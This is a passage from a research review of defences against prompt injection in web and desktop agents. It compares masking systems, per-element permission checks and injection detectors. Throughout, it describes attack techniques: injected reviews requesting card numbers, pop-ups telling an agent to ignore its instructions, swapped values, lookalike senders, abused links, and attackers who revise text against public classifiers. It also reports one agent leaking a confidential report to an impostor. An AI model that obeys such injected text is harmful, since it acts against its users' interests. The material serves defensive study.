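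Ordinary code then applies three more checks on every page. It discards any rule that would trust more than half of the page, unless the rule deliberately covers the whole page, as for a reference manual. It marks a trusted element as untrusted if the same text also appears in an untrusted one, because an attacker might get her words repeated in a trusted spot. And it passes trust from a container to an inner element only if that element lies within the container's area on the screen, which deals with cases like Amazon's product grid.

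A few things become visible without a rule, such as cookie banners from known providers and files that the user created. Another exception, the capacity shortcut, uncovers text that is too limited to hold an instruction. The whole text must match one of 24 fixed patterns, such as a price, a date, a file size or a star rating. The code rejects almost all characters from outside the basic English set, so lookalike letters don't get through. The shortcut doesn't apply if neighbouring elements would become visible too, since several harmless fragments could add up to a sentence. A false price can still mislead an agent.

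Writing rules for every page would be slow, so SA-CUA uses one set for all pages whose web addresses share a pattern. It finds the pattern by replacing the variable parts of an address with wildcards. A post in Reddit's book forum uses the same rules as a post in its programming forum, but the page that lists the book forum's posts has a different pattern and gets its own rules. If an agent reaches a page with a new pattern, SA-CUA writes rules on the spot. One round of rule-writing uses less than a fifth of the tokens that the agent uses on a typical successful task.

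Seip and colleagues tested reuse on 123 screen captures by applying rules that the model had written for a different capture. The rules exposed no untrusted free text when the two web pages shared a template, but they exposed 4.8% of it when the pages came from the same site and had different templates. A container that holds only the operator's text on one kind of page may hold users' posts on another. Distrusting by default protects against missing rules, but not against a rule that trusts the wrong part of the page.

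### SA-CUA and UCM on the same pages

To test the labels, Seip and colleagues collected 160 screen captures from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs. They divided the captures into 20,744 rows and labelled each one by hand. A row is a visible element that shows something no other row covers. Of the 8,515 untrusted rows, 2,048 could hold only limited content, such as a date. The other 6,467 could hold free text or images, and these are the rows that matter for prompt injection.

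SA-CUA and UCM each ran with two labelling models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna. UCM works only on websites, so its results cover the 115 web captures.

| System and labelling model | Free untrusted rows exposed | Trusted rows masked |
|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| UCM, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| UCM, GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

The table gives web results for both systems. With desktop programs included, SA-CUA still exposed no free untrusted rows and masked 76.8% and 61.8% of the trusted ones.

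These figures for UCM are far worse than the miss rates of 0 to 10.5% that its developers' results imply. Several differences in method could explain the gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

UCM and SA-CUA define untrusted content differently. UCM's labeller is told to look for text and media that could hold an injection and to leave counts and scores alone, so it was bound to do badly on rows that are untrusted only under SA-CUA's broader test. It exposed over 93% of the rows with limited content, but this is hardly a failure under UCM's own definition. Looking only at free rows removes much of this effect, but probably not all. For example, a branch name on GitLab is free text that somebody other than the operator chose.

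Seip and colleagues also counted rows, whereas Nikolić and colleagues counted groups. If a labeller misses one type of comment that appears 50 times on a page, that is one error by the group count and 50 by the row count. The row count also has no equivalent of the lenient rule for containers and their contents. Mapping UCM's selectors to rows by their position on the screen may introduce further errors.

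The sites and models also differed. UCM's developers tested three sites with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer test adds sites such as Wikipedia, where a labeller might easily mistake user-written articles for the publisher's own text.

SA-CUA's developers ran the comparison themselves. They wrote the definition, chose the pages, labelled the rows and operated their competitor's system. I see no sign of unfairness, but a test built around one system's definition tends to favour that system, so an independent team should repeat it.

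Even so, the direction of the result is plausible, because a labeller that marks unrecognised regions as trusted will expose more content than one that hides them.

A system that exposes more than a third of free untrusted text can't serve as a security boundary, so among these results only SA-CUA's could qualify. However, zero errors in 6,467 rows don't prove that the true rate is zero, and the test pages contained ordinary content, with nobody trying to get text into a trusted region. On the web, SA-CUA also hid more than half of what the agent was entitled to see.

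### What an agent can do behind the mask

Seip and colleagues then ran whole agents, with and without SA-CUA, on tasks containing three types of attack. In the tasks adapted from WASP, the injection is unrelated to the user's request. In those adapted from another benchmark, RedTeamCUA, it presents a harmful action as a required first step. In a new set of tasks, it replaces a value the task needs, for example by offering a malicious copy of the software the user wants. This last type can pass through a quarantined model's restricted answers because the false value has the same form as the true one. SA-CUA therefore also checks such values against trusted sources before the agent may act on them.

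The researchers added two sets of harmless tasks, a small selection from the desktop benchmark OSWorld and the tasks that UCM's developers had written for their own test websites. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

| Tasks | Number | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, SA-CUA | Completed, unprotected | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated injection | 42 | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
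| Harmful first step | 65 | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Swapped value | 78 | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, harmless | 36 | – | – | 58.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM's tasks, harmless | 99 | – | – | 90.9% | 50.5% |

An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while the completion rates are averages. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, SA-CUA again stopped every attack and completed 38.9% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% without protection. A version of CaMeL for computer use, which writes its whole plan before it sees the screen, also stopped every attack. But it completed only 8.3% of the OSWorld tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, so SA-CUA is a clear improvement on it.

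The attacks in these tests were fixed before each run, and the researchers describe none that targets the labelling rules. The zeros show that SA-CUA stops injections that often work on an unprotected agent. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows SA-CUA and searches its rules for a mistake.

Some of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't find a masked button, such as the one that sorts flights by price. Others were impossible under SA-CUA's rules. In one, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a supermarket, using an account number that appears only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA has nothing trusted to compare the number with, so it can't make the payment. UCM would let the agent complete the task by asking the quarantined model for the number, but whoever controls that page's text could then supply a different one.

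The researchers also ran SA-CUA with the masks but without the checks on values or the limits on where the agent could click. In single runs, 0% of the unrelated injections, 1.5% of the harmful first steps and 3.8% of the swapped values succeeded, so most of the protection came from masking. Removing the checks and limits didn't restore completion of UCM's harmless tasks, which fell from 52.5% to 47.5%. This suggests that the masks account for much of the lost usefulness, although this version of the agent had also lost its tool for uncovering buttons.

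Agents do much better when people write the labels. On ten purpose-built, hand-labeled websites, Nikolić and colleagues found that three agents completed as many tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, only four of 41 kinds of task required free text from a masked region, such as a contributor's name, and agents could complete those once the user approved the text.

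Choudhary and colleagues also masked pages using handmade rules. Over 400 harmless web tasks, their agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, against 55.12% for an ordinary agent. Results varied by setting, with losses of up to 13.4 percentage points and gains of up to 20.4. These experiments used different tasks and models from SA-CUA's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that an agent can work well on masked pages if the right regions are masked. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that UCM's method could write the rules automatically. Their security proof would then depend on a labeller that missed about a tenth of the untrusted groups on GitLab.

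Seip and colleagues tested two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, without masking on ten of their harder attack tasks. They ran the models through Anthropic's computer-use service with its standard safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight tasks and fell for two attacks, both e-mails from a lookalike sender. The user had asked it to send a confidential sales report to a colleague, and it sent the report to an impostor who used the colleague's name.

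Opus 5's result is encouraging, but ten attacks are far too few to establish a security boundary, and nobody had adapted them to that model. SA-CUA handled a similar task by looking up the colleague's address in the user's contact list and uncovering only the message from that exact address. The impostor's message stayed blacked out, so its wording had no effect.

Nikolić and colleagues propose that site owners mark the untrusted regions of their own pages, much as they already use the Content Security Policy standard to tell browsers which restrictions to enforce. OpenAI already asks owners to add accessibility tags so that its Atlas browser can use their pages more reliably, and a trust label would be a small addition. Until the bow tie shop adds one, an agent shopping there must use either a labeller that may let through the attacker's review or one that may hide the "Add to cart" button.

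## Rating each button and link from its position on the page

The attacker's review can do little harm if the agent can press only the buttons needed for the purchase. Prismata, which Villa and Tan built with colleagues at UC Berkeley, works on this principle. It hides untrusted content where it can, as UCM and SA-CUA do, but it also judges each button, link and form field separately against the user's task. Its models read some of the page's text because a button's label is often the best evidence of what it does. To limit the danger, Prismata shows them only a narrow slice of the page at a time.

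### How Prismata sets permissions

The DOM is a tree, so each element has a single chain of ancestors leading back to the top of the page. Villa and Tan call this chain, including the element itself, the critical path. For an "Add to cart" button, the path might run from the page to the main section, the product panel and then the button, with the reviews on a different branch.

Prismata repeats these steps each time the agent looks at the page:

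1. A policy model reads the user's task, and nothing from the page, and decides whose content the task requires. The choices are the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and outside companies such as advertisers.
2. The action gate takes each element that the agent could click or fill, and gives a language model its critical path and the task. The model judges whether the task needs that element.
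3. The Biba parser, named after the integrity model, works down from the top of the page and labels elements by who controls them. It sees an element and its ancestors but not its children or siblings. It locks each label before revealing the next element, and a child can never be more trusted than its parent. If it meets a cue that outsiders' content is coming, such as the class name "customer-reviews", everything below gets the untrusted label unread.
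4. Untrusted content that the task doesn't need disappears from the agent's view. Content that it does need becomes read-only.
5. Ordinary code gives each element the lower of its two permissions, from the gate and the parser, and rejects any action that exceeds it.

The customer asked for a well-reviewed bow tie, so Prismata keeps the reviews as read-only text. If she had asked for any bow tie, it could have removed them, and the agent would never have seen the injection. Instead, the agent reads the injected request for her card number and may decide to obey it. However, buying a tie doesn't require replying to a review, so the gate should have disabled the "Reply" button.

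This works only if the agent has no other way to act. In the main tests, the agent could use page elements, open and switch tabs, and move through its browsing history. In the WASP tests, it could also go straight to any web address, which gives Prismata no page element to check. An agent with that ability needs a separate check on addresses, like the one in Chrome.

### Three places for an injection

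Villa and Tan call a label "injection-free" if the decision behind it took in no untrusted content from the critical path. Because the final permission is the lower of two, an attacker must corrupt both the gate and the parser to raise it. Whether she can corrupt both depends on where her text appears.

Suppose her review tells the agent to reset the customer's password. The "Account settings" button is in the menu at the top of the page, and the review isn't one of its ancestors. The gate therefore receives the same input for that button whether or not the review exists, so the review can't affect the permission the gate assigns. Even if the attacker fooled the parser completely, the final permission could not be higher than the gate's.

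Sometimes an attacker can get text onto the path. Suppose the shop describes each review's container to screen readers using the reviewer's display name. The attacker calls herself "Required checkout step", and her name now lies above the "Reply" button. The gate reads the name and may believe it. But the container sits inside a larger one with the class "customer-reviews". The parser reaches that class first, labels everything inside as users' content and stops before it gets to the name. The final permission can't exceed the parser's, so "Reply" stays disabled. (The parser reads each element whole, so a warning on the same container as the name would have come too late.)

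The argument fails if the shop's software generates meaningless class names and nothing above the display name indicates a review. Both the gate and the parser then read the attacker's words. The rule about parents doesn't help, because every element above the name has the developer's label, so the parser can give the name the same label. Both models may still judge correctly, but the design no longer guarantees it. Still, only elements beneath the injection are at risk, which excludes "Account settings".

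Even where the argument holds, it shows only that the attacker did not influence the deciding label, which can still be wrong. The gate might wrongly treat the account settings as necessary for buying a tie, perhaps because the shop keeps delivery addresses there. The parser also has to recognise the cues. If it treats a class called "ugc-wrap" ("ugc" stands for "user-generated content") as part of the shop's layout, it will then read the attacker's display name.

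### How often pages lack a cue

Villa and Tan assembled 5,664 pages to find out how common the unprotected arrangement is. Half came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, one from each of 2,832 popular domains. The other half came from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Villa and Tan counted every path from the top of a page to a piece of untrusted content.

| Paths to untrusted content | Number | Share |
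|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something to click or fill underneath | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Also with no earlier cue | 94 | 0.10% |
| Also not leading to a link | 15 | 0.017% |

The percentages look small partly because most of the 90,408 paths end in plain text with nothing to click beneath it. Of the 1,086 paths where a cue matters, 94 (8.7%) lacked one. Those 94 lie on at most 1.7% of the pages, which is still low and supports the idea that shops rarely put their menus inside customer reviews.

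One language model annotated this corpus by flagging content from users, hosted parties and outside companies, and treating everything else as the developer's. A second looked for the first cue on each path. The researchers refined the first model's instructions using pages they had checked by hand, but they give no error rate for either model. Any untrusted content that the first model missed was left out of the count. If the second model wrongly reported a cue on 5% of the 992 paths where it reported one, the true number of paths without a cue would be about 144 instead of 94.

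A language model is in one way well suited to judging cues, because the parser is also a language model and a cue is useful only if the parser detects it. However, the annotating model read the path to content already flagged as untrusted. The parser has the harder task of detecting the cue without information about what comes next.

### Are links harmless?

The drop from 94 to 15 depends on treating links as harmless. Following an ordinary link sends the website a GET request, which by convention only retrieves a page. Sites are supposed to use other types of request, usually POST, for changes such as placing an order. Villa and Tan assume that sites follow this convention, in which case clicking a link within a site can't carry out an attack.

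Nothing enforces the convention. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, a server can alter its state even when it answers a "safe" request, for example by keeping statistics. Keeping statistics is harmless, but a badly built online shop might also change a customer's e-mail address when her browser opens a certain link, and an attacker could put that link in a review.

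*When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) measured how strictly sites separate the two types. The researchers visited the 10,000 most popular sites, recorded POST requests and resent them as GET requests, both with and without the original data. On 407 sites (4.1%), at least one GET request with the data got a response equivalent to the POST's, while the same request without the data did not. They could run this comparison on only 2,734 of the sites, and the rate among those was 14.9%.

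Most of these requests probably can't hurt anyone. The largest group, about 31%, involved searching or filtering. An equivalent response also doesn't prove that the server changed anything. But Golinelli and colleagues were never logged in and avoided requests that looked destructive, while a shopping agent is usually logged in. On two sites, they also found that the server checked a security token on the POST version of some requests but not on the GET version. The assumption about links is reasonable for most sites but too weak to support a guarantee.

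The count also has a problem, because only 57 of the 79 links that Villa and Tan set aside were ordinary links. The other 22 were elements that a page labels as links for screen readers. A script may determine what those elements do, and it need not send a GET request. Including them raises the number of remaining paths from 15 to 37, or 0.04%.

Prismata's stated scope is attacks that misuse the site the user is visiting, which excludes links to other sites. But in the main attack tests, the attacker tries to send the agent to a malicious website, and a click on the malicious link counts as a success. Counting these clicks is more sensible than excluding them, since a single click can be enough to infect a vulnerable browser.

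The defence in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It treats every click or navigation on a trusted site as a possible change to the user's account, because an agent can't predict what the site's scripts will do. It doesn't infer labels, on the grounds that only a site's operator can supply them for each element. This avoids the risk in Prismata's handling of links but requires operators to do the labelling.

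### Tests against attacks

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of GitLab, a shop, a discussion forum and other sites. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-ups that resembled advertisements, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked or filled in the injected content. One pop-up contained an offer of a shortcut to finishing the task, another contained a claim that the task was already complete, and a third contained a command to the agent to ignore its instructions. The figures are averages of three runs.

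| Attack | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, Prismata | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Fake completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

On average, Prismata reduced attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, but some of that reduction came from the agent's own behavior. Villa and Tan also recorded how often Prismata itself removed the malicious content or made it unclickable, which was 93.1% of the time on average and 88.4% for the shortcut attack. In the remaining cases, the agent could have clicked the pop-up but mostly didn't. A more tempting pop-up might have succeeded more often, so the 93.1% is a better guide to how Prismata would perform as a security boundary.

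Pop-ups also aren't a good test of the action gate's main purpose, which is to stop an injection from misusing the site's own buttons. The WASP test measured this more directly, using an injection that tried to change the e-mail address on the user's account. The injection never succeeded with Prismata. Without Prismata, it succeeded once in 21 attempts in one setting and never in the other, so there was only one successful attack for Prismata to prevent.

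In another test on 20 tasks, adaptive versions of the pop-ups succeeded 65 to 100% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against Prismata. This is encouraging, but Villa and Tan say little about how they adapted the attacks. Two of the three did worse against the unprotected agent than the originals had in the main test, so the adaptive versions may not have been much stronger. I would put more weight on a test in which the attacker searched real sites for a path without a cue and wrote text for that spot.

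When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, a drop of about one ninth. The agent failed more than two thirds of its tasks even without Prismata, so this result gives only a rough idea of how much a better agent would lose.

Judging so many elements takes many requests to language models. Over 20 tasks, Prismata raised the estimated cost from $1.11 to $1.62, and the time spent on model requests grew about two and a half times. The cost would have been about $2.92 higher if Prismata had not reused earlier work, which it can do because sites repeat their layouts from page to page.

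### Comparison with a human expert

To check the parser's labels, Villa and Tan took four harmless pages from each of five WebArena sites and had a web security expert label them by hand, which took about an hour per page. They then ran Prismata with the expert's labels and with those of six language models, and compared which elements remained available to the agent.

Precision is the share of the elements a model permitted that the expert also permitted. Low precision means false trust, which is the dangerous error. Recall is the share of the elements the expert permitted that the model also permitted, and low recall means false distrust.

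All six models had a precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, 98.69%, but also the lowest recall, 82.69%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 95.14%. The open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.5, tended to be overcautious. If false trust is the main concern, GPT-5.4-nano is the best choice, even though an agent using it would lose about one in six permitted elements.

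But a poor labeller can still have high precision. Suppose the expert would permit 95 of a page's 100 elements. A labeller that permits all 100 has a precision of 95%, although it blocks none of the five dangerous elements. A designer needs to know what share of the dangerous elements gets through, and precision and recall don't measure this.

Even at GPT-5.4-nano's precision, the expert would have blocked about one in 76 of the elements the agent was allowed to use. These mistakes happened on ordinary pages with no attacker present, and the case argument doesn't rule them out because it covers only the attacker's influence over labels. Villa and Tan acknowledge that one wrong label on a critical element could let an attack through, although Prismata's other restrictions might still contain it.

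### Images and attacks within the task

Prismata filters the text version of a page, so it doesn't protect an agent that also looks at a screenshot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes pop-up attacks whose text appears only in the screenshot. These attacks scored at least 84.7% on each of the benchmark's three measures against undefended agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B. Villa and Tan suggest extending Prismata's permissions to screenshots, but they have not built this.

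Attacks that stay within the task, such as a fake review that sways the choice of tie, are harder to deal with. Prismata checks which field the agent fills in but not what it types there, so if the agent is allowed to enter a delivery address, an injection could presumably make it enter the attacker's instead of the customer's. Some tasks, such as answering messages from strangers, require the agent to act on untrusted content directly. For these, Villa and Tan suggest handing the work to a separate, quarantined agent.

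Zverev and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 28 linked websites they built. In six of their 56 attacks, the attacker gave no instructions and only supplied false data that the task depended on. UCM stopped all the attacks that used instructions, but 43% to 63% of the false-data attacks succeeded, depending on the model. SPIDES hides untrusted text from the agent by default, and if the agent reveals some, the user must approve any later click on a trusted site. It stopped every attack of both kinds, assuming an ideal user who refuses every unsafe request, and required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

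Prismata wasn't in the study, but its design suggests it would be vulnerable to false data, because the agent can read the reviews and then press "Add to cart" without asking the customer. With SPIDES, the customer would have to approve that click, but she would still need to notice that it was the wrong tie.

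## Rating content by reading it

Much of what an agent reads has no page structure to rate. An e-mail or a PDF, for example, often arrives as one block of text. Even in the bow tie shop, which does have page structure, Prismata leaves the reviews readable when the task needs them. A detector can rate all of this text because it uses only the words. A developer can place one in front of an existing agent without retraining its model or mapping any websites. However, the attacker controls all the evidence the detector uses.

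### Classifiers and model judges

One kind of detector is a classifier, usually a small model that developers train on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for one such classifier, gives examples in which "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. Many real texts are less clear-cut, so the choice of threshold matters. A lower threshold reduces false trust by catching more attacks, but increases false distrust by blocking more harmless text.

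The other kind is a model judge, a general language model instructed to decide whether a text contains an attack. It needs no special training, and a developer can tell it what the user asked for, which helps it recognise instructions that don't belong. But it is slower and costs more to run. It also usually gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, so a developer who wants it to miss fewer attacks must rewrite its instructions rather than lower a threshold.

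### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 is a free classifier from Meta. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects, and checks a full-length input in about a tenth of a second. According to the model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta trained the classifier on public collections of harmless web text and prompts, public collections of attacks, attacks it generated itself, and attacks from its tests of earlier versions.

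The classifier reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or roughly 400 words of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a harmless page of 20 segments would trigger at least one about 18% of the time.

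Prompt Guard 2 labels each input "benign" or "malicious". Meta defines malicious text narrowly, as text that explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also looked for subtler text that might divert an agent from its task. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), Meta's paper on the larger system that includes Prompt Guard 2, explains that this caused too many false alarms because the classifier didn't know what the user wanted. "Please send payment to the account below" is normal in a supplier's invoice but alarming in a review of a bow tie, and a classifier that sees only the words can't tell these cases apart. Meta therefore restricted Prompt Guard 2 to attacks that are recognisable from their wording alone.

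On Meta's private benchmark, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The first version caught only 21.2% at the same false alarm rate. The two versions look much closer on another common measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model card gives the first version 0.987 and the second 0.998, though *LlamaFirewall* gives the second as 0.98, possibly a misprint. A developer who compared only the AUCs would hardly notice how many attacks the first version missed at a false alarm rate users might tolerate.

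Meta built this benchmark from datasets it had not used for training, which is a stricter test than many detectors get. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check the result.

### Testing on unseen datasets

Researchers usually gather several datasets of attacks and harmless texts, train a detector on part of each, and test it on the rest. The detector has therefore trained on text from every source in the test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the test results.

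Fomin, of the security company Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts included injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) and ordinary office e-mails. The detector was a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. With the usual method, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996.

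Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. (Two similar datasets counted as one.) This approximates an agent reading text from a source that the detector's developers never collected. The AUC fell to 0.912. Probes on three other models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. On six datasets with official test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.4 points, although accuracy with and without the dataset was measured on different samples. One of the six contains only harmless e-mails by employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company would soon turn off an assistant that blocked that share of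 its mail.

The choice of underlying model also had effects that would be hard to predict. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks hidden in the results of an agent's tools. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

One possible explanation is that detectors learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector can do well on those by learning, for instance, that anything formatted like an Enron e-mail is harmless. The datasets are easy to tell apart, as another classifier identified the correct one 96.6% of the time.

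To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that ideally each correspond to one concept. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight that a classifier gives to feature *j* after training on every dataset, and *w*ⱼ(−*i*) the weight it gives to that feature when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ [ *w*ⱼ(−*i*) / *w*ⱼ ]

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing, so its apparent value came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below about 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama 3.1 8B (28%) were shortcuts, as were 44% on Gemma 3 27B.

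The 28% depends on the cutoff, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 produces shares as low as 14% or as high as 56%. More importantly, removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features substituted for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in accuracy. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't eliminate the drop either. The drop is well supported because it appeared with every model, but its cause is still uncertain.

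### Indirect attacks on agents

The injection in the bow tie review is an indirect attack, meaning it reaches the model through content the agent reads rather than from the user. Fomin tested three ready-made detectors on such attacks: Prompt Guard 2, Meta's content moderation model Llama Guard, and Llama 3.1 8B used as a judge. The table compares them with Fomin's own probe, which was not trained on the dataset it was tested on.

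| Detector | Indirect attacks caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 7.1% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

The conference abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* describes this range of 7 to 37% as a failure of all three ready-made detectors. That is a fair warning to anyone who relies on them to protect an agent, but a little harsh as an overall assessment. Prompt Guard 2 raised very few false alarms, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Llama Guard is mainly designed to recognise requests for harmful content, and it caught 97.4% of those. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better. Fomin's probe did best in Fomin's own test, but it needs access to a model's internals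 and still missed almost half of the indirect attacks.

Prompt Guard 2's 37.3% is consistent with its 97.5% on Meta's benchmark. Meta tested it on explicit jailbreak techniques, which it is meant to detect, but an indirect attack doesn't have to use them.

The model judge was also very sensitive to its instructions. Fomin tested four versions of them on about 10,000 indirect attacks and harmless texts. At the extremes, one version caught 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. The latter also flagged 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset. A published detection rate for a model judge therefore means little without the exact instructions and the false alarm rate on the kind of text the agent will read.

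Two commercial-style classifiers trained on prompt injections show the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Protect AI's caught only 8% of the indirect attacks and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

### Posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment, usually under the supervision of the people who set them up. Its posts give some idea of what agents read when other agents write the content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) analyses 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days. That is too many to read carefully, so the researchers used a language model to help classify harmful content and reviewed high-risk samples by hand. Such a review can show how many of a model's alarms are false. To estimate how many attacks the model misses, people also have to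 read a random sample of the posts it rated harmless.

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports an experiment by Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of Zenity Labs. They published posts linking to a website they controlled, and more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints visited it within a week. In separate laboratory tests, agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus largely ignored simple prompt injections. Posts that told a story about a subject of interest to agents worked much better.

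Detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 are best at recognising crude injections, which capable agents increasingly ignore without help, but the posts that influenced the agents read like ordinary posts. The experiment doesn't measure how many of the successful posts a detector would have caught, and following a link is much less serious than handing over a card number. Still, a detector benefits an agent by stopping attacks that would otherwise have worked, so a test set full of crude injections can exaggerate that benefit.

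Filters that compare meaning instead of phrases have a similar problem. Some systems of cooperating agents convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and exclude agents whose messages look unusual. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) finds that stronger attackers can defeat these filters with messages whose embeddings resemble those of harmless messages.

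### Attackers who revise their text

Testing a detector on a left-out dataset shows how well it handles unfamiliar text, but not text written to fool it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used attacks written to fool each defence to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences add protective wording to the model's prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

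Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested with static attacks, a fixed set that had worked against earlier models, or with automated attacks that did not account for the new defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they revised repeatedly based on how the defence responded. A program made the revisions in some tests, and people made them in others through a competition with over 500 participants.

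Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. For two of the defences that reword the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to over 95%. For Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. The team used each defence's own style of evaluation, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

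The four detectors did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Google's Model Armor and Prompt Guard (for which Nasr and colleagues cite the *LlamaFirewall* paper), and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

The automated attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which is a generous assumption for a closed service such as Model Armor. It is quite realistic for Prompt Guard 2, because Meta publishes the model. The attacker in the bow tie shop can download it and test drafts of her review at home, where neither the shop nor the customer will notice. People also succeeded with less feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them broke every one. (That doesn't mean that each participant could.)

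Many of the successful texts read like routine notices, and the detectors could not have flagged them out of context without also flagging many harmless texts. The same difficulty led Meta to narrow Prompt Guard's task. More training examples may help with unfamiliar phrasing, but they can't help a detector determine whether the shop or a stranger wrote a notice if both would use the same words.

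A detector can watch what the agent does instead of judging the wording of the content. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the content it read is probably directing it. Adaptive attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when they did.

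These results show that a low success rate for static attacks is almost no evidence of security, though they are a year old and don't show that every later detector would fail. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Fomin treats tests on unseen datasets and tests against adaptive attacks as complementary, because a detector that copes well with unseen datasets may still fail against somebody who studies it.

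### A detector has to read the attack

A program deletes the attacker's words before the input reaches UCM's labeller, but a detector has to process those words to rate them, so the attacker can influence its verdict.

How much this matters depends on the kind of detector. A small classifier only outputs a score, so it can't obey an instruction, but an attacker can search for wording that lowers the score. A model judge is a language model, so it is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker can write text that addresses the judge directly or gives it a plausible reason to approve. Nasr and colleagues found that models used to grade the results of safety tests can also be fooled, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

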